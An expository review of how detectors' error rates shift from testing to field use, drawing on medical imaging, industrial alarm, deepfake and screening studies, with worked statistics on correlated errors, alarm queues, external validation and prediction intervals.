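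The comparison with the unaided person also assumes that she would keep her skill if the hospital switched the detector off. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for its staff to stay in practice. The better its automated checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation trains its staff less. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Gan and Gan chose the parameters, so the figures don't describe a real workplace. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because doing so minimises its expected costs, so such a loss can happen without complacency.

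The organisation also knows at once that its checker has failed. In the illustration, it could then raise the false-alarm rate it accepts from 5% to 20%, which would increase detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. A radiologist who doesn't know that a detector has got worse has no reason to make that adjustment.

### Shared errors

Human and machine often look at the same image, and whatever makes a healthy patient look suspicious to one may do the same to the other. If their evidence has a correlation of r among patients with the same true condition, the standard formula for two full scores becomes

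best joint d′ = √[(d′H² + d′A² − 2r × d′H × d′A) / (1 − r²)]

This changes the most pessimistic case above, in which poor conditions cut the radiologist's d′ to 1.33 and the detector's to 2. If all the extra spread has a single cause, such as dense tissue that raises her suspicion and the detector's score by the same amount, the correlation is 0.56 and the best joint d′ is 2.02, compared with 2 for the detector alone. The radiologist then adds almost nothing as a check, even though her own judgement is still far better than chance. The earlier limit of 2.23 assumed that the same conditions affected her evidence and the detector's in unrelated ways, which is implausible when both come from the same image.

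Reaching even 2.02 requires the radiologist to allow for the overlap. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study people who neglect it, treating the machine's advice as entirely new evidence when part of it repeats what they have already seen. In their model, each partner sees a set of cues. The overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has, and a person who neglects it counts those cues twice.

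They find that, with high overlap, improving a weak machine can make the team worse, because each improvement gives the person more evidence to count twice. For a radiologist with a d′ of 2 who already has 90% of the machine's cues and takes its advice at face value, their formulas imply that the advice lowers her accuracy whenever the machine's d′ is below about 1.8. At worst, though, her accuracy on an equal mix of positive and negative cases drops only from 84.1% to 83.1%. Double counting seems more worrying when combined with overtrust than on its own.

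A person who neglects overlap may also do better by trusting the machine less than its accuracy warrants. If she gives its advice half weight, the break-even point falls from a d′ of 1.8 to about 1.55, so fewer machines can harm her performance. But she also gains less from a good machine. At 50% overlap, the machine alone beats the team once its d′ exceeds about 2.4 with half weight, compared with about 2.5 with full weight. Training operators only to trust a detector more could therefore help if the detector is strong and independent, but do harm if it is weak and redundant.

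Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with advice from one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, although GPT-4o alone did better than the people it assisted (88% against 85%). The workers gave the advice about a quarter of the weight they should have. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, so the experiment gives little evidence about the harm from high overlap. I expect much more overlap with medical images, since both partners work from the same pixels.

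Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue for a stricter limit, that once the correlation between two partners' errors passes a threshold, no method of combining their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. This seems to conflict with the bell-curve model they start from, in which two equally good partners gain something at any correlation below 1. Their formula is also exact only for partners who are barely better than chance. At 80% accuracy it gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach, while their plain-language explanation gives 0.8. Their data support a weaker claim, that more shared errors seem to mean smaller gains. Among 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average from combining answers, and those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically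 distinguishable from zero. The formula is not reliable enough for a hospital to use in deciding whether to buy a detector.

### More alarms, less time for each

The calculations so far include no limit on the radiologist's time. In the running example, the number of alarms per 10,000 patients rises from about 310 in the test to about 980 in the field, and someone has to check them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, states the basic constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. If a department has set aside 30 hours per 10,000 patients, each alarm gets nearly six minutes at the test rate and less than two at the field rate. The paper adds that the institution learns only from the errors its reviewers catch. As volume grows, so does the number of undetected errors, which don't appear in its records.

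Waiting times rise much faster than the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a classic result for queues in which work arrives at random:

average wait = [busy share / (1 − busy share)] × [(1 + variability) / 2] × average time per item

The busy share is the fraction of time the reviewer spends working, and variability is the variance of the time per item divided by the square of the average time. Suppose that an alarm takes five minutes to check on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, and that the reviewer is busy 30% of the time at the test rate. An alarm then waits about two minutes on average. At the field rate, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is about an hour and a half. A reviewer who was busy more than 32% of the time at the test rate could never catch up at the field rate.

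Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers under this pressure have good reason to check less. Time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so the best policy for the whole queue is to let more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Their model concerns drafts written by AI, where a missed error creates more work later and lengthens the queue. A missed tumour may also create more work, because the patient may return sicker and need more care. A radiologist who hurries through alarms in a busy week may therefore be responding sensibly to the queue, and telling her to be more careful would not give her more time.

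*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds a machine whose reliability drifts. The machine handles low-risk cases alone and sends those above a risk threshold to human experts. When the queue is long, the best policy raises the threshold so that people see fewer cases. When the machine becomes less reliable, the best policy lowers the threshold so that people see more, provided that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. During a period of low reliability, the machine needs more checking just as the queue is filling up, so there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

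The model has a provable limit. If the average number of cases that people must check for safety exceeds what they can check, then under any policy either the queue grows without end or unsafe cases go unchecked. The average covers good and bad periods together. A department that can check 600 alarms per 10,000 patients could therefore cope with periods at 980 if they took up less than about 43% of the time and the rest ran at 310, though a backlog would build up during every bad period. The department would also have to notice when a bad period had begun, because in the model the machine's current reliability is always known.

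### A second detector behind the first

A second machine can reduce the number of alarms operators must handle by checking them first. Cazares calculates the effect for her air-cargo screener, which flags 90 of 100 bombs and 500 of 10,000 harmless items. A more complex and expensive scanner then examines only those 590 items. It raises an alarm on 88 of the 90 bombs and 25 of the 500 harmless items, so staff search 113 items by hand instead of 590. The two-stage system finds 88% of the bombs, and 78% of its final alarms are real, compared with 15% for the first scanner alone.

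The second scanner's task is easier than the first's because bombs make up 15% of the items it scans instead of 1%. The gain shrinks when bombs are rarer. At one bomb in 10,000 items, the same two scanners would produce about 28 false alarms for each bomb found, still far fewer than the 556 from one scanner. Like the staff who search by hand, the second scanner never examines the ten bombs that the first one missed.

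The figure of 78% depends on the second scanner wrongly flagging only 5% of the harmless items that the first wrongly flagged. A developer who measured 5% on ordinary cargo can expect the same rate on these items only if the two scanners' false alarms are independent, and they may not be. If both scanners react to density, a crate of cheese that sets off one is likely to set off the other. If the second scanner flagged half of the 500 false alarms instead of 5%, only 26% of the final alarms would be real.

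Independence doesn't protect the system against a change that affects both scanners. If cargo in the field doubles each scanner's false-alarm rate, final false alarms quadruple from 25 to 100, and only 47% of final alarms are real even if the second scanner still finds 88 bombs. Before buying, a manager can check for shared errors fairly cheaply by running the second scanner on a few hundred harmless items that the first has flagged at a working airport, and comparing its false-alarm rate on those items with the rate on the data sheet.

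## Detectors retested on data from new places and conditions

The cheapest way to find out how much a detector's error rates change in the field is to test it on data already collected elsewhere. A researcher runs the detector on recordings or images from another plant, website or hospital and compares the results with those of the original test. In medicine this is called external validation. No operator takes part, so the results describe only the detector, not the team.

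A retest is easiest to interpret when only the data change. Many researchers also retrain the detector or reset its threshold for the new data, so their results apply to a method of building detectors, not to a particular finished detector.

### Industrial alarms

Factories and power plants use detectors that watch hundreds of sensor readings for signs of a fault or an attack. Developers mostly test them on simulators, because real plants rarely release their data. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard test in this field, and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium.

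Blakely altered recordings of normal operation as an attacker might, for example by slightly changing a setpoint or replaying old readings in place of live ones. Blakely made each type of alteration the same way on both processes, scaling its size to each sensor's usual range. In the main comparison, every altered value stayed within the permitted range, so an alarm that trips only outside that range would not have gone off.

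The detectors also had the same settings and the same permitted false-alarm rate, 0.1%, on both processes. At that rate, a detector that checks a reading every 30 seconds is allowed about three false alarms a day. But each detector learned what was normal from the process it was tested on, and its threshold was set there too, so resetting the threshold can't recover any of the losses below. The table shows the share of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each type.

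| Alteration | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small setpoint changes | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Linked sensors shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Degraded sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Replayed readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
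| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The neural detectors averaged 49% on the simulator and 4% on the plant. The classical statistical detectors stopped detecting only one alteration, the oscillating flow, but the table makes them look slightly better than they are. It gives the best result in each group for each alteration, picked afterwards, and the best of four classical detectors will tend to beat the best of two neural ones. To get all the classical results in the table, a plant would have to run several detectors at once, and four of them could produce up to 12 false alarms a day.

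The low figures are also not as bad as they look, because they count readings rather than attacks. An hour-long attack covers 120 readings. If a detector flags 10% of them, the control room gets 12 alarms in an hour instead of the usual one every eight hours, and somebody would probably notice. A detector that flags 1% would raise about one alarm, which would look like a false alarm.

Some failures follow directly from what a detector measures. One of the classical detectors scores how quickly readings change. Adding a constant to a sensor's readings doesn't affect the change from one reading to the next, and on the plant this detector did no better than chance against such shifts. It did worse than chance against a sensor frozen at a false value, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. Other detectors, which compare levels, caught the frozen sensor easily. No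 detector of any type caught the replayed readings, which were genuine readings from an earlier time.

The two processes differ in many ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so the comparison can't show that simulation caused the drop. Blakely also added the alterations to finished recordings, so the plant's controllers could not react to them. Of the plant's labelled segments, 96.4% show steady running, and none covers a startup, a shutdown or a period of trouble. Blakely expects that neural detectors might outperform other detectors in those periods, but this can't be tested until someone records them.

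In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar drop with ordinary faults such as clogging and overheating. They trained and tested 30 methods on the same simulator and then on three sets of recordings from a small distillation plant in Germany. They measured performance with the F1 score, an average of the hit rate and the positive predictive value that gives more weight to the lower of the two. The mean F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the plant recordings.

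With an F1 score of 0.532 on the plant data, the typical method was probably not much use. Faults took up 25%, 41% and 36% of the three plant test sets, so a detector that always reported a fault would average 0.50 on the usual version of the F1 score. This comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version that compares stretches of time instead of single readings. The simulator, on the other hand, may be too easy, since they cite a finding that even an untrained neural network can score above 0.93 on it.

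They give three reasons for the gap. Sensor noise at the plant was 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator, faults developed gradually instead of as sudden steps, and automatic controllers partly compensated for the faults and so hid them. The noise reduces d′ by widening the spread of scores, as in the tumour example. The other two also reduce d′, because they bring the average fault closer to normal operation.

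The two plant studies disagree on whether neural methods outperform classical ones. Hartung and colleagues found that the best neural methods beat the best classical ones on all three sets of plant recordings, with a mean F1 score of 0.624 against 0.562. One likely reason for the disagreement is that they searched for good settings for every method on every dataset, for up to 24 hours each, while Blakely set the neural detectors' options once and never adjusted them. Hartung and colleagues also tried 26 neural methods, compared with Blakely's two. A plant with the staff to tune a neural detector on its own data may get results closer to those of Hartung and colleagues.

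### AI-generated media

The clearest case of finished detectors failing on new data comes from deepfakes, which are images, video or audio generated or altered with AI. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They then ran published detectors, unmodified, on this material.

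Chandra and colleagues report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for calling an item fake. For each medium, the table gives the AUC range of the three published detectors, their range after they were retrained on 60% of the new collection and tested on the rest, and the AUC of the best commercial detector.

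| Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on 2024 material | AUC after retraining | Best commercial AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives these falls as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual video scores imply an average of about 41%. The percentages understate the loss because a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 is therefore a total loss, and most of the nine detectors came close to that. Assuming bell curves of equal width, d′ is √2 times the z-score corresponding to the AUC, so the best video detector's d′ fell from about 2.5 to about 0.5.

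Retraining helped a great deal for audio and somewhat for video, so the files contained much of the information the detectors needed, but the detectors had not learned to use it. Retraining helped much less for images, perhaps because the collection has too few of them. The audio labels give commercial detectors an advantage when used to score them, because when labellers could not trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

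The new material came from newer generators than the old tests and covered more varied subjects and languages. It was also harder, because people tend to submit items they can't judge for themselves. The collection may represent a fact-checker's work well. On a social network that scans every upload, far more cases would be easy, and the published detectors might do better than these figures suggest.

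Ordinary editing accounts for part of the difficulty. Even after retraining, accuracy was 18% lower on audio clips with background music and 9% lower on images with overlaid text. Chandra and colleagues compared different files, not the same file with and without music, so other differences between the files may contribute. People who make fakes often add music, which can be a deliberate disguise.

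Deliberate attack is a separate problem from routine image processing, but Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) test the two together in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*. They altered a strip of each fake image to fool a detector and designed the change to survive the resizing and compression that sharing platforms apply. The attack worked, but every score they give for altered images includes it, so the results don't show how much resizing and compression alone reduce accuracy. They also give two quite different AUCs, 0.705 and 0.938, for what appears to be the same attack on the same detector, so the size of the attack's effect is uncertain.

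A detector can also keep most of its separation on new material and still fail because of its threshold. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors, including five commercial services, on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake, using the default thresholds a customer would get. They didn't test the detectors on easier data, so the results don't show a drop, but they do show how much of a detector's separation can be lost by using a default threshold.

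TruthScan, one of the commercial services, had an AUC of 0.923 but flagged only 28 of the 79 fakes. It raised no false alarms on the 21 genuine images, so the obvious remedy is a lower threshold. If its scores for genuine and fake images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would find about 64% of the fakes instead of 35%. Hive, another service, had the same problem, with an AUC of 0.900 and 24 fakes flagged. The model GLM-5.2 had the opposite problem and flagged all 21 genuine images as fake. It was right on 71% of the images, compared with 79% for a detector that labelled every image fake.

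Neural Defend did best, with an AUC of 0.979 and 99% of the fakes flagged. The data don't support the suggestion by Deshmukh and colleagues that it and one other service, alone among the detectors in the study, could plausibly be used without human review. Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images, a false-alarm rate of 14%, and with so few images the true rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. If one upload in a hundred were fake, only about one alarm in 15 would be real at a 14% rate. Everyday photographs are surely easier to classify than these, which the researchers hand-picked to be difficult. They call the collection a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in use.

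### Medical images

Medicine has many more retests than the other two fields, enough to review together. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested image-reading algorithms on data from outside their development. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade-press account of the review, more than 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, apparently describing the same review, defines "substantial" as a fall of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

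The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because chance alone would lower about half the scores even if the outside data were no harder than the original data. Developers also tend to pick the version of an algorithm that did best on their own data, which makes the original score a little too high. The 24% figure matters more, because a fall of 0.10 is large. For example, with bell curves of equal width and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the hit rate from 75% to 43%.

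Those algorithms are several years old, but *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), which reviews studies published between January 2022 and June 2025, still describes doubts about performance at other hospitals as a major barrier to clinical use. Reviews of single diseases show that the losses are uneven. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists results before and after a change of data. One algorithm that analyzes brain scans rose from 96.4% accuracy on research data to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu. One that analyzes speech fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of its training. Another, which analyzes movement and handwriting, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language it had not been trained on. These are single studies, but the pattern is plausible because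 speech varies between countries more than the brain does.

Scores can also rise on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of algorithms for a cancer of the eye, found three with external tests. Their AUCs changed from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861. The review suggests that the first gain may reflect differences between the two groups of patients rather than a better algorithm. Another possible reason for a rise is that the outside data are easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions that one retest reviewed by Yu and colleagues used a public collection of breast ultrasound images that turned out to contain very straightforward examples.

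An average can hide large differences between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review of algorithms that diagnose an autoimmune disease, found an average hit rate of 92% in 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in nine with external ones. But the prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which the result of one new study should fall, runs from 32% to 99% for hits and from 1% to 47% for false alarms. Part of that width comes from differences between algorithms, so the intervals overstate the uncertainty for a hospital that has already chosen an algorithm. Even so, that hospital can infer very little about its own hit rate from the 90% average.

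Published retests may also overstate how well detectors generally perform on new data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies had tested their algorithm on outside data, and suggested that teams with stronger algorithms may be more inclined to run such tests. If so, algorithms that have not been retested would do worse on average than the ones in these reviews.

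### Does the best detector in the test stay the best?

Researchers disagree about how safe it is for a buyer who distrusts the absolute figures to assume that the detector with the best test result will also be the best in use.

The main evidence that classifiers which do better in tests also do better on data from elsewhere comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They measured the accuracy of a wide range of image classifiers on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. When they converted both accuracies to standard deviations, using the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (Φ), and plotted one against the other, the classifiers lay close to a straight line. Nearly all of them did worse on the new data, but their ranking mostly held. There were exceptions,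 including the detection of tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals, where the relationship was much weaker.

Blakely's plant study gives this view some support. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detectors' rankings in the simulator and at the plant had a Kendall's tau of 0.54, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). About 22% of the pairs of detectors were ranked in the opposite order at the plant. With so few detectors, tau is uncertain, and Blakely claims only that the association is positive, not that it is statistically significant. Detection rates in the simulator did not reliably predict those at the plant, as the results for the neural detectors show.

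D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a training procedure can produce many detectors that do equally well on the test, even though they may work in different ways. They trained several copies of the same system, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. In one example, the system looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

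The tumour example shows how this can happen. Suppose one detector uses the texture of the tissue and has a d′ of 3. Another combines a weaker measure of texture, with a d′ of 1.8, and the brightness of the image, with a d′ of 2.4. Brightness is informative at the test hospital because its sickest patients are scanned on a machine that produces brighter images. If the two cues are independent, the second detector's d′ is √(1.8² + 2.4²), which is also 3, so no test at that hospital can separate the two detectors. At a hospital that scans everyone on the same machine, brightness is unrelated to disease and only adds noise. The texture detector still has a d′ of 3 there, but the other detector's d′ drops to about 1.1.

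This doesn't directly contradict the straight line, which can describe many detectors well even if a few lie far from it. D'Amour and colleagues also studied detectors whose test scores were almost the same, so ranking them by those scores meant little. Something similar happened to the image detectors that Chandra and colleagues retested. Their AUCs were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 on the original tests, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.56, respectively, on the 2024 material. The order reversed, but the differences are so small that this may well be luck.

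In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the line, on which classifiers that do better on the original test also do better on new data, often appears only because researchers average over very different cases. They searched several standard collections for groups of cases in which the classifiers that did better on the original test did worse, and found some that contained more than half of the new data.

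In the brightness example too, the detector that does better in the test and on average can be worse for some patients. Suppose a plainer detector uses only the weaker measure of texture, which gives it a d′ of 1.8, and that 80% of the new patients come from hospitals with the same scanning habit as the test hospital and 20% from a hospital with a single machine. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and the threshold halfway between their averages, the detector that uses both cues is right for 93% of the first group and 71% of the second, or 89% overall. The plainer detector is right for 82% of both groups, so it would be better for the fifth of patients who come from the single-machine hospital.

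Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups with a reversed ranking, and a search of a large enough collection will always find some by chance. Their result is still hard to dismiss because the groups are large. It is less clear what a hospital should do about the result, since the search requires cases from the new setting whose true diagnosis is already known.

The plant study supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. Blakely found that detector rankings agreed less between different kinds of attack on the same process (a median tau of 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator) than between the two processes for the same attack (0.60). The kind of attack therefore affected the rankings more than the process did. Hartung and colleagues tested methods on sets of recordings that contained different faults, and found that no method was best on every set.

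Test rankings seem fairly good for separating strong detectors from weak ones when the candidates vary widely and the targets stay the same. They are much less useful for choosing among the top few, which is usually what a buyer needs to do. An engineer could reasonably use the simulator to rule out the worst of Blakely's 11 detectors, but would need recordings from the plant to choose among the rest and to tell the control room how many attacks the chosen one is likely to miss.

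## How developers estimate real-world variability

Developers usually have to estimate a detector's field performance before its users do, because they need the estimate to choose a threshold and fill in the data sheet. A control room, for example, can wait for recordings from its own plant before relying on the detector. A good estimate covers both average performance in the field and how far performance at one hospital, on one road or in one month may differ from that average. Developers can estimate this spread in several ways, each of which can miss variation that another would catch.

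*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, describes two properties data should have, soundness and completeness. Data are sound if every case is one the detector could really receive, and complete if they cover every case it could receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve because rare events leave few records and nobody can record an event that has not happened yet. The committee adds that even identifying what is missing can be very difficult.

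### Random hold-out data

Developers usually start by setting aside a random share of the data, building the detector on the rest, and then testing it on the share they set aside. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises US government test teams, gives 10% to 30% as the typical share. Before that final test, developers often choose the detector's settings by k-fold cross-validation. They divide the remaining data into, say, five parts, train on four and check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking.

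A random hold-out set shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training cases. It gives a fair estimate of field performance only if the field produces the same mix of cases as the collection. The guidebook tells testers to verify that the training and held-out parts are statistically similar. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the hold-out set contains no hospital, camera or season missing from the training data. If a detector flags 860 of 1,000 held-out tumours, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate is about 84% to 88%, but this interval applies only to tumours from the same hospitals.

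The estimate is also likely to be too high if nearly identical cases, such as two scans of the same patient, appear in both the training and test data. Splitting the data by patient prevents this. Splitting by date is a stricter test, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) recommends for software that filters computer-security alerts. A developer might train on the earliest 70% of the data, test on the latest 30%, and report how performance declines over time. The test then includes changes that occurred in the later months, but it can't include changes that happen after the data was collected.

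### Leaving out one site at a time

A developer with data from five hospitals can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been used once for testing. Each test resembles a small external validation.

Suppose the five hit rates are 92%, 88%, 90%, 84% and 76%. Their mean is 86% and their standard deviation, s, is 6.3 percentage points. With n hospitals, the two intervals a developer might report are

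confidence interval = mean ± t × s / √n

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For 95% intervals and five hospitals, t is 2.78. It would be 1.96 if the developer knew the true standard deviation instead of estimating it from five numbers. The confidence interval, which describes the average over all hospitals of this kind, runs from 78% to 94%. The prediction interval, which describes the result at one new hospital, runs from 67% to 105%, or in practice to 100%. One of the five hospitals is already below the confidence interval, so a hospital manager should not use that interval to forecast the result at a single hospital.

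Testing at more hospitals affects the two intervals very differently. The table assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70–100% | 55–100% |
| 5 | 78–94% | 67–100% |
| 10 | 81–91% | 71–100% |
| 20 | 83–89% | 72–100% |
| 50 | 84–88% | 73–99% |

With enough hospitals, the developer can make the confidence interval as narrow as they like, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than about 74% to 98%, because the hospitals themselves differ.

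This calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but it has two technical faults. One is that it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which fits percentages near 100 poorly and here gives an impossible upper limit of 105%. A better method converts each hit rate h to a logit, ln[h / (1 − h)], calculates the interval on that scale and converts the limits back to percentages. This gives a prediction interval of 59% to 97%. The lower limit is eight points below that of the simple version, which was therefore too optimistic about the hospitals with the lowest hit rates, where accuracy matters most.

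The simple version also leaves out sampling error within hospitals. If each hospital contributed only 50 tumours, chance alone would give the measured hit rates a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The true hit rates would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, not 6.3. With 500 tumours per hospital, chance would account for very little of the spread. Statisticians use random-effects models to separate sampling error from true differences between hospitals.

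Both intervals assume that the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the five, and no formula can correct for a poor choice of hospitals. Hospitals that share data for research may well be larger and better equipped than the average customer. If they are, the true range for customers could extend well below 67%.

Even if the five hospitals are a random draw, a sixth could do worse than the lowest result so far, 76%. Each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of this is one in six, whatever the shape of the distribution.

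### Listing the operating conditions

Engineers test a detector for roads or battlefields across a list of conditions that might affect it, such as weather, light, speed, camera type and target type, because there is no clear set of sites to leave out. Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test, so engineers choose a subset using methods known as design of experiments. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every pairing of levels from any two conditions, so that fog, for example, occurs once with each type of camera and once with each type of target.

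The same 16 tests include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three levels, so they will probably miss a failure that happens only when snow, low sun and an old camera occur together. They will certainly miss any factor that nobody listed.

These methods also estimate results between the tested points by assuming that performance changes smoothly. This is reasonable for an aircraft, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. But according to the Department of Defense, many machine-learning systems can change their output abruptly after a tiny change in the input, and usually no theory predicts where. It warns that design of experiments therefore tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst behaviour.

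To build a list of test scenarios, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, asked experts in financial services to fill in a worksheet describing how they use AI, who uses it and what could go wrong. The researchers then used a language model to expand six broad uses, such as cyber defence and reports of suspicious transactions, into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed the drafts at each of three stages. The researchers suspect that unrealistic scenarios explain some of the gap between laboratory and field results. That is plausible, though a procedure based on experts' descriptions will tend to miss what they haven't yet encountered.

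### Stress tests and simulated degradation

In a stress test, the developer takes cases whose true status is known and makes them harder, for example by blurring or darkening an image or adding noise. This needs no new data and shows how quickly the hit rate falls as conditions get worse.

A stress test measures how well a detector works under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in use. Suppose a detector finds 92% of pedestrians in clear images, 80% in moderately blurred ones and 50% in badly blurred ones. If the three types make up 90%, 8% and 2% of images in the field, the overall hit rate is 90%. If they make up 60%, 25% and 15%, it is 83%. The stress test results are the same in both cases, so the developer has to get the shares from another source.

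Simulated damage can also be too simple. A developer may simulate rain by drawing streaks on a clear photograph. Real rain also darkens the sky, wets the lens, makes the road reflect headlights and puts pedestrians under umbrellas. A detector that works on the streaked photograph may not work when all of these happen at once.

Testers can search for inputs that make the detector fail, using each result to choose the next test, instead of testing fixed levels of damage. The Department of Defense recommends this for finding worst cases between the points of an ordinary test plan. The method is good at finding failures but poor at estimating how common they are, because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause them.

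Simulators can produce thousands of scenes that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. The guidebook quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to follow simulation with real-world tests that check whether the two agree in extreme cases as well as ordinary ones. The guidebook also says that a simulation may miss important failures if it doesn't run the system's actual software on the intended processors.

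The guidebook suggests using principal components analysis to compare the main patterns of variation in artificial training data with those in real data. A large difference is a warning sign, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because the detector may depend on a subtle relationship that the main patterns don't include. Developers usually can't tell in advance which relationships will matter.

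### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled field data

Once a detector is connected to real equipment, developers have many cases but often do not know their true status. Statisticians have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without that information.

The simplest method estimates a detector's accuracy from its own confidence. If the detector is well calibrated, 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of a tumour have one. Its expected accuracy is then the average probability it assigns to its own answers, which developers can calculate from unlabelled cases. This works even if a clinic sends more borderline cases than the test contained, provided that each score still corresponds to the same chance of a tumour.

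In the tumour example, with an even mix of patients and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the detector is right 93% of the time in the test but only 84% of the time in the field, where its scores vary more. Its average confidence in the field is still about 93%, because the wider spread moves many scores far from the threshold, where the detector is almost certain of its answer, including many on the wrong side. Average confidence therefore doesn't reveal the kind of change the developer is worried about.

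Another method runs two detectors on the same cases and counts how often they disagree. If both have the same accuracy and their errors are independent,

share of cases on which they disagree = 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

If two detectors are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 27% of cases, and a developer could calculate the 84% from that disagreement rate. But if half of each detector's errors occur on the same cases, they will disagree on only 16%, and the same calculation will give an accuracy of 91%. Two detectors trained on the same images may well share that many errors.

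A more modest approach is to check whether the inputs have changed. The Department of Defense describes this as the usual way to detect drift, the decline in performance as conditions change. Software compares recent inputs with the data used for training and testing. The system must record its inputs and outputs for this, which designers may resist because no single mission needs the recording. The comparison can also flag harmless changes, such as a new scanner that alters every image, and miss important ones, such as a rare new type of tumour that hardly affects the overall statistics.

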